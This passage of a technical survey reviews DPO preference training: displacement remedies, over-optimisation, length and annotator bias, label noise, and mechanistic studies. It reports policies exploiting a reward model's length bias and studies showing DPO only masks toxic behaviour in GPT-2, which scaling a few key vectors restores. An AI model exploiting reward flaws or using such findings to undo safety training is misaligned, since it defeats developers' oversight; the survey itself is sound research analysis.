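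The evidence that DPO-Positive improves results is encouraging but limited. DPO-Positive beat DPO in both of the AuxDPO paper's tests on MMLU-Pro. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on school mathematics, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each method. A variant that Li labels DPOP, the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive, scored 53.6% against DPO's 49.8%. The p-value was 0.019, well above the 0.0026 threshold that Li set to account for the number of comparisons. No alternative beat DPO by that standard, but with five runs each, a real gain of four points could easily fail to meet it.

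*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* uses the same abbreviation for a different method, which penalises the reference model's most likely response. Squeezing tends to shift probability to such responses, so the penalty is a plausible countermeasure. The method beat DPO and SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Softening the push on the rejected response

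Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. With log-ratios $a_w$ and $a_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_w - f\,a_l\,]\big)$$

The same pair of gradients, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, shows the trade-off:

| $f$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
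| 0.75 | −0.5 | −1.75 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Yang and colleagues prove that, for one step, the gain for the chosen response is proportional to $(1-f)\,v_w \cdot v_l$. In a Llama 3 8B SFT model, this product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so DPO-Shift should help on most of them. The corresponding term for the margin was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. They report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat. With $f$ below 1, however, the partition function no longer cancels, so the method loses some of DPO's theoretical basis.

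The DPO-Shift paper illustrates the cause of displacement with a pair in which both responses are "Female." This is a bad label, but it cannot cause displacement in ordinary DPO, because identical responses have identical gradients, which cancel. The paper's other example, two slightly different sentences about someone taking a coke out of a cooler, is a better illustration. With the DPO-Shift loss, the gradients for the identical pair would no longer cancel, and training would raise the probability of "Female."

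*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes an earlier step in the derivation of the loss. It replaces the KL penalty with other measures of divergence, chosen to make the resulting loss less prone to driving the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

A correction may help mainly when ordinary DPO fails badly. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adds a correction to several losses. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but SimPO's only from 36.36 to 36.37. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, DPO scored 22.7% without the correction, about what guessing would give, and 60.9% with it, the same as uncorrected SimPO. The large gain therefore came from fixing a run that had collapsed, and a lower learning rate or a different β might also have prevented the collapse.

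### Fresh samples and SFT on both responses

Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, as text from another model often is. Ren and Sutherland argue that this partly explains why DPO tends to work better on fresh samples from the current policy. But generating and judging those samples takes compute, and two samples from the same model can be very similar. In the refusal experiment, the model's own samples led to severe displacement, while human-labelled responses from a range of other models did not. The runs on human-labelled responses used a learning rate five times lower, but the contrast suggests that fresh samples help only if the two responses differ enough.

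Ren and Sutherland also tried a cheaper approach, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so pushing them down squeezes less. Two judge models compared the result with the usual pipeline:

| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
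| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model starts DPO slightly worse than one trained with the usual pipeline, because it has learned to imitate bad responses, but overtakes it during DPO. The judges disagree about the size of the gain. This remedy would be a poor choice if the rejected responses were dangerous, since DPO might not fully remove what the model learned during SFT.

### Displacement under LoRA

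There appears to be no published comparison of displacement under LoRA and full fine-tuning, and theory gives little reason to expect LoRA to prevent it. Razin and colleagues prove that for a single prompt with one-token answers, the chosen token cannot lose probability if only the output matrix changes and the hidden vector stays fixed. LoRA adapters usually leave the output matrix frozen and change the hidden vectors, so the proof does not cover them. A low rank might worsen displacement by making different responses share more of their gradient, or it might reduce displacement by limiting how far the policy can move.

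Yuan's experiment shows that a small adapter can make rejected responses far less likely. The adapter changed 0.034% of the model's parameters, in 8 of 32 layers. But the likelihood term kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, and Yuan did not run full fine-tuning for comparison.

Li compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, but reports only accuracy in mathematics. DPO scored 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% with full fine-tuning, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Both used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is low for an adapter, so measuring displacement in these runs might mainly have shown that the LoRA policy had moved less. A fair comparison would measure the chosen responses' log-probabilities when both policies had reached the same margin.

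## Over-optimisation, length and biased labels

A policy can also get worse in ways that the DPO loss does not reveal. The quality of its text may fall after an early peak, and its answers may grow far longer than those in the dataset. It can learn a bias that the annotators share, in which case accuracy on held-out pairs still looks good because their labels carry the same bias.

### Quality that peaks early

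In RLHF, a policy optimised too far against a reward model starts to exploit the model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this over-optimisation by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would also over-optimise.

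Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased, its win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after only 25% of an epoch and got worse with more training.

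The smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its performance declined almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. The study included no larger models.

The win rates fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

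Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise followed by a fall more than it supports this exact formula.

Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate. As the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, the win rate first rose and then dropped, so some likelihood displacement accompanied the improvement. A developer therefore needs to save several checkpoints within the first epoch and compare the text they generate.

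### Why the pairs leave other responses free

Each preference pair constrains only the difference between two log-ratios. A dataset of 60,000 pairs sets at most 60,000 constraints, and a single prompt has far more possible responses than that. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The data contain one label favouring A over B and one favouring B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, whatever the probability of C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, even though the second policy produces C, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time.

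Rafailov and colleagues checked that this can happen in actual training, not only in theory. They ran SFT on a small recurrent network using the preferred one of two short action sequences, then trained it on that single preference. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both training sequences became less likely.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Some of the additional DPO solutions favour unseen responses. PPO's KL penalty on newly generated text discourages such solutions. However, PPO can over-optimise too, because its reward model is also trained on only a narrow set of responses and may overrate unfamiliar ones.

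One remedy for over-optimisation uses LoRA adapters to detect where the preference data are inconclusive. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference pairs into separate subsets and train one adapter on each with a modified DPO loss. To generate text, they take the lowest probability that any adapter gives each response, after a correction for scale, and renormalise. Suppose one adapter gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which renormalise to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, so the response on which the adapters agree becomes more likely.

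Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the result has to match, whereas ordinary DPO needs data that cover all policies. The proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, with no generalisation between them. In practice, the method improved on DPO for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the 34-billion-parameter Yi. Extra adapters take little memory, but each is trained on fewer pairs, and generation has to run all of them.

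### Fresh samples against a fixed dataset

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its use of new responses during training, so comparing the two doesn't show the effect of either difference alone. Later work has tried to separate them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a clear advantage for online methods, which train on new samples from the policy. Neither poor coverage nor poor quality of the offline data could explain the gap on its own. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at generating good responses.

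Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran the most informative test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. They also trained Llama with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. A program checked the mathematics answers and a reward model scored the chat responses. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks in the table.

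| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. The offline runs did worse because their responses became outdated as the policy changed. Training on another model's text cannot be the cause, since the starting model generated those responses. In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step (58.9 on MATH500), but in chat that interval made training unstable.

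*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses online DPO mathematically. In each round, the latest policy generates both responses in every pair, so the data can include the kinds of responses the policy now produces, even if the original dataset had few like them.

However, fresh samples do not correct a flawed reward. Lanchantin and colleagues saw chat responses grow longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length, and they chose checkpoints by a length-normalised score to limit this. Online DPO on chat alone also cut the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Online training thus reintroduces some of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, and it also requires generating text during training.

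The evidence for using fresh samples over a fixed dataset is now stronger than the evidence for using PPO or GRPO over the DPO loss. Offline DPO remains useful for experiments with little compute. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice of algorithm.

### Why answers get longer

The DPO margin adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, the margin grows by 5, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. When the rejected response is longer, the same update reduces the margin. These effects cancel only if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

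Annotators tend to favour longer answers, and a small β greatly amplifies that preference. For example, if a reference model stops with probability 1% after each token, its responses average 100 tokens. If each extra token adds 0.0005 to the reward, a response with 100 more tokens wins only 51.2% of comparisons. But at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by $e^{0.005}$ for each token, which raises the average length to about 199. With a reward just above 0.001 per token, or a 52.5% win rate for 100 extra tokens, the optimum has no finite length. Real models' lengths follow a different distribution and training stops short of the optimum, so this example only illustrates how strong the amplification can be.

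Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed a similar jump in length. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

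The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. Checking the implicit reward on held-out pairs from the same dataset would not have revealed this length bias.

### Penalising length

Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The partition function still cancels, and the loss becomes

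$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 1. The starting gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because the length term alone gives the chosen response a 73% probability of being preferred. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

The penalty kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length without significantly changing the win rates judged by GPT-4, even though GPT-4 favours long answers. The win rates were up to 15 or 20 points higher than those of ordinary DPO runs with answers of similar length.

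On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The penalised policy kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and less than 40% of ordinary DPO's KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO peaks early because it quickly gains from longer answers, which the judge rewards, and then learns little more. This cannot fully explain over-optimisation, because Rafailov and colleagues found in a later study of summarisation that the penalty did not prevent the decline and might have worsened it.

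Other corrections change how the loss counts tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) separates the part of the likelihood that comes from extra length and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better results. SamPO (2024) samples the token log-ratios of the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number of terms. This corrects the length bias from summing over tokens, but the labels still reflect the annotators' preference for longer responses.

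### A parameter for the annotators' bias

*BA-DPO*, from September 2026, takes a more general approach. The developer declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as length, formatting or a type of name. The loss then includes a bias parameter $\theta_k$ for annotator $k$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \theta_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose $\theta_k$ is 0.65. At the start of training, a pair in which only the chosen response has the attribute gets a gradient weight of 0.34, since bias explains part of the vote. If only the rejected response has it, the weight is 0.66, since the vote went against the bias. Pairs that match on the attribute keep the ordinary DPO loss. A simpler version uses one parameter for all annotators, so it doesn't require a record of who cast each vote.

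The main experiment used the signed responses described earlier, with 7,177 pairs from UltraFeedback and four votes per pair from a pool of 60 simulated annotators. The annotators' average bias towards female-coded and Black-coded names was about 1 on the log-odds scale, although a third of them were biased against Black-coded names. The table shows the probability of each type of name, with BA-DPO using one shared parameter per attribute.

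| Model and attribute | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, female-coded | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black-coded | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (LoRA), female-coded | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (LoRA), Black-coded | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 | 93% |

DPO's large shift follows from its objective. When two responses were identical except for the name, the one with the female-coded name won about 72% of the votes, a log-odds of 0.95. At β = 0.1, a policy that fitted this exactly would raise its log-odds of using such names by 9.5 and use them more than 99.9% of the time, though training stopped well before that point.

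BA-DPO ended with about two-thirds of DPO's KL divergence and a similar score for writing quality. A version with separate parameters for each annotator gave nearly the same policy, and its estimates had correlations of at least 0.95 with the planted biases. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the group of annotators with the highest loss, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. It targets disagreement between groups, so it has little effect on a bias they share.

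This was a favourable test, because the simulated votes followed the same formula that BA-DPO assumes. The developer also has to declare every relevant attribute. When the team declared only the gender-coded one, BA-DPO removed 28% of that shift and almost none of the other. The reported probabilities also differ from what users would see. The 0.5-billion-parameter reference gave Black-coded names a total probability of 0.52, but under common sampling settings, which favour the most likely tokens, it signed 79% of its answers with such a name.

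### Why votes cannot separate bias from quality

Suppose annotators compare identical texts under two names and choose the one with the female-coded name 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1. These votes would be equally likely if the name added nothing to quality and every annotator had a bias of 1, if the name made the response better by 1 and nobody was biased, or if quality and bias each contributed 0.5.

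Collecting more votes does not resolve this ambiguity. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response with the attribute, and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias, leaves all predictions unchanged. The votes can therefore be used to estimate only how annotators differ from one another, and only if enough of them judge the same pairs. The choice of $c$ does affect the policy, however. Moving a bias of 1 into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of using the name by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

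In BA-DPO, the policy's shift and the bias parameters both start at zero, but the bias parameters have a much higher learning rate, so they fit the shared preference before the policy does. The policy therefore keeps roughly the reference's rate for the attribute. This depends on the training setup, because the loss alone does not guarantee it. When the team assigned votes at random to 60 bias parameters, each parameter learned slowly, and the method removed only 25% of the gender-coded shift and 14% of the other shift.

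A developer can also set a target rate. The team trained the biased DPO policy on its own answers under different names, with a fixed offset in the loss. This calibration lowered the probabilities from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47 without any new votes. An equal rate is a plausible target for names, but length has no such target because a longer answer is sometimes better. Votes from annotators known to be unbiased could determine the target for any attribute, though the team leaves that to future work.

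### Length bias with real annotators

The same team tested length on MultiPref, which has 30,847 votes from 227 real annotators after ties are removed. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Long responses won 73% of the comparisons that included one. The "gap" in the table is the policy's accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in length minus its accuracy on the others. The length penalty is the one from Park and colleagues, with $\alpha = 0.005$.

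| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, shared parameter | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| Length penalty | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. The length penalty removed 77% to 89%, but the team regards its negative gap as a sign of overcorrection. This assumes that an unbiased policy would have a gap near zero. If longer answers in this dataset are often better, a good policy might well have a positive gap, so the table cannot show which method corrected length by the right amount. The scores from the reward model used as judge cannot show this either, because at 8 billion parameters they rose with length across the methods. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, so equalising the number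 of terms did not remove the preference for length.

A stronger penalty, at the published value of $\alpha = 0.02$, cut the small model's answers to just 138 tokens and raised the share containing Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. With β = 0.1, this penalty multiplies a response's optimal probability by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ for every token, which may be why it shortened answers so much.

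*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as optimisation pressure moving from one bias to another. In reinforcement learning experiments, a length penalty shortened answers as intended but made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that successful corrections, substitutions and overcorrections can look identical on a fixed set of test responses, even to someone who knows the true reward. Developers therefore need to examine the corrected policy's own outputs, including attributes they did not try to change.

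### Randomly flipped labels

Random mistakes make preferences look weaker without pulling the policy in any particular direction. Suppose 90% of people prefer a response and 20% of votes are flipped by accident. The recorded share is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and at β = 0.1 the margin that minimises the DPO loss falls from 22 to 10.5.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. If $\varepsilon$ is the assumed error rate, the loss is

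$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

For a pair with one label, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and β = 0.1, the target margin is 13.9, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite target. Smoothing thus limits how far a single wrong label can push the policy, but it does not recover the true preference. In the example with many votes, smoothing lowers the best margin further, to 5.9.

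Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, reverses the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so the best margin returns to 22. The correction has a drawback when each pair has only one label. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient weight starts at 0.83 and never falls below 0.33, so the gradient keeps favouring a larger margin on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. The correction relies on similar pairs with correct labels to cancel these errors.

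Both methods assume one error rate for the whole dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, instead give each pair its own noise term and penalise its size with a coefficient $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the optimal noise term caps the pair's gradient weight at $\lambda$. Ordinary DPO gives a weight near 1 to a pair that the policy confidently ranks opposite to its label, as happens with mislabelled pairs late in training. Setting $\lambda = 0.3$ limits that weight to 0.3. The cap also slows learning from correct labels that the policy gives a low probability.

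Their full loss adds Park and colleagues' length term and a likelihood term that discourages the policy from drifting to responses outside the data. None of these noise corrections removes a bias that annotators share. If most annotators favour long answers, their votes agree with one another, so nothing marks those votes as errors.

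## What DPO changes inside a model and whether it lasts

A model can stop producing an unwanted kind of text without losing the ability to produce it. Generated text alone doesn't show whether the ability is gone, so researchers have compared models' weights and activations before and after DPO. Another approach is to train the model further after DPO and measure how much of DPO's effect remains.

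### Toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They concentrated on its feed-forward blocks. Each neuron in such a block has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the model's hidden vector $x$ in proportion to its activation:

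$$\text{output of the block} = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $f$ is the activation function. The team trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's hidden vectors, which gave them a toxic direction. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to it. These vectors mostly promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

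For DPO, the team made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with GPT-2's ordinary continuation as the chosen response and a deliberately toxic one as the rejected response. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, and the toxic value vectors were still there but activated less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden vector that moved it away from the region where the toxic keys respond.

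To check this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic key vectors by 10. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic capability instead of removing it. The test shows that the toxic vectors still worked, but it is weaker evidence about how fragile the DPO change was, since larger toxic keys would presumably make the original model more toxic too.

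They suggest that the KL penalty kept the changes small and spread out. But the DPO loss has no separate KL term, and nothing in it restricts individual weights. A low learning rate and a short run would also leave the weights close to where they started.

### A change spread over many neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used activation patching to test how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those activations, patching them should have reproduced most of its effect. The table gives toxicity scores.

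| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. A shift can reduce toxicity even in a neuron whose value vector points away from the toxic direction. For example, if the vector has a component of −1 along that direction and the neuron's activation is −0.10, the neuron contributes +0.10 to toxicity. Raising the activation to −0.05 halves that contribution.

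Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation. Patching all four groups matched or exceeded most of DPO's effect. This partly follows from how the groups were defined, because they contain every neuron that moved the model away from toxicity, between 52% and 58% of the total. The remaining neurons moved it towards toxicity, so DPO's net effect was the difference between two large opposing sums.

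The team also imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduced toxicity. On Llama this gave a score of 0.241, the same as DPO, but the overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO.

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities and that a small disruption anywhere in the network could bring them back. The first claim fits their measurements well, but the second is less certain, because a change spread over 200,000 neurons might also be hard to undo by disturbing a few. Their method also assumes a single toxic direction. When they tried three on GPT-2, the same neuron could count as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

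### Whether DPO adds a fixed direction

If DPO shifts hidden vectors in much the same way for every prompt, adding one fixed vector to the activations might reproduce its effect. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO essentially does shift them this way. They start from the single-token case described earlier, where DPO pushes the final hidden vector along $W_w - W_l$, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. For a given pair of tokens, this direction is the same for every prompt.

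In one study, researchers trained Llama 2 7B with DPO at β = 1 and measured how the final hidden vector changed on new prompts. The change for each prompt had a cosine similarity in the high 0.9s with the average change. Subtracting this average change from the DPO model's hidden vectors almost restored the original model's behaviour. Adding a preference direction to the original model improved its scores up to a point, after which the text drifted off the subject.

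A high cosine similarity can still hide important differences. If two prompts produce changes of (10, 1) and (10, −1), each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the average, even though their second components have opposite signs. The experiment also used β = 1. At the more common lower values, the policy usually moves further, and the changes might be less uniform. The paper's conclusion that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe" goes well beyond evidence about the geometry of activations.

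Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the derivation also has a gap. Different pairs of tokens have different vectors $W_w - W_l$, so the single-token case alone doesn't give a common direction across examples. For whole responses, that case applies exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ.

Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the attention matrices with the ordinary DPO loss, using prompts that each named a concept the response should express. For 150 concepts and six models, they compared the adapter's average shift with a fixed direction computed from contrasting examples. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for changes in how a text develops an argument. They acknowledge that when agreement is low, a different fixed direction might still match the shift. Their training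 also rewarded the adapter for responding differently to different concepts, so ordinary DPO on a single kind of preference may well produce a more uniform shift.

Developers sometimes train only a fixed direction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used bidirectional preference optimization (BiPO), which applies a DPO-style loss to a single vector added at one layer of a frozen model. Depending on the vector's sign, the model sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. The model without the vector serves as the reference, much as a LoRA model does with its adapter off. Even a rank-1 adapter is more flexible than a fixed vector, because the size of its shift depends on the input.

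Findings also differ on where in the network the change occurs. Raina and colleagues report a nearly rank-1 change in the upper layers of Llama 2. Yang and colleagues found the largest reductions in toxicity in later layers, though they measured it with a direction taken from the last layer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, places the effect in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Copying four principal components of the tuned model's activations at one middle layer into the base model had almost the same effect as copying all the components.

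That evidence is weak for DPO. Chaudhury used 80 preference pairs and compared the base model with Meta's released instruct model, so the result reflects all of Meta's post-training, not just DPO. Layer 8 also stood out in a regression, but its coefficient was negative, meaning that patching had less effect the more that layer's activations had changed.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

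The toxicity studies suggest that someone with access to the weights can easily undo DPO. Plaut tested whether ordinary further training also undoes it, using agents with simulated tools on 144 tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record. Afterward, it asked the user for the dose.

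Language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The four starting models were already unsafe, so safety training had to come first. Plaut had expected them to be safe and helpfulness training to make them less so. All the training used DPO with LoRA, on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. This gap may have helped avoid the problem in the earlier refusal experiment, where similar responses led DPO to reduce refusals.

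Each run trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, with three random splits. The model that scored the training data never scored the results. The table averages the reported rank-16 scores over the four models and both judges.

| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
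| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both together | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

To calculate the share of the safety gain that persists, Plaut uses the helpfulness-only model as the baseline:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S, H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

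For Phi 4 at β = 0.05, safety was 1.55 after helpfulness training alone, 2.66 after safety training alone and 2.39 after both in sequence. Compared with helpfulness training alone, safety was 1.11 higher after safety training alone and 0.84 higher after both, so persistence was 0.84/1.11, or 76%. Across the four models, persistence ranged from 64% to 105% and averaged 84%, the figure given earlier for rank 16. The corresponding figure for helpfulness was close to zero, at 11% for β = 0.05 and 4% for β = 0.1.

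Across all the training set-ups, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.77. Training on both goals together gave a result on the same line. The data did contain examples of better behaviour, since GPT-5.1 scored above 2 on both measures. But the combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal, so a shortage of data may partly explain the result.

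These results differ from those of earlier studies of chat models, which, according to Plaut, found that further training can erode refusals even when the data is harmless. Here safety mostly meant checking before acting, and the later training was not designed to remove that behavior.

The table also suggests a less encouraging explanation. Helpfulness training alone did not make the original models more helpful. Their average score was 2.22 before and 2.21 after, at both values of β, so using this training as the second stage is a mild test of whether safety lasts. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, but doubts it. It did affect the safety-trained models, raising helpfulness by about 0.14 and lowering safety by about the same amount. The near-zero persistence of helpfulness is also less striking because there was no initial gain to preserve.

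### How far the reference explains the persistence

After the first stage, Plaut merged the adapter into the model, used the result as the new reference and trained a fresh adapter. The second stage therefore measured departures from the safety-trained model. In theory this matters a great deal. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and both stages reach their exact optimum, the final policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_S(x,y) + r_H(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

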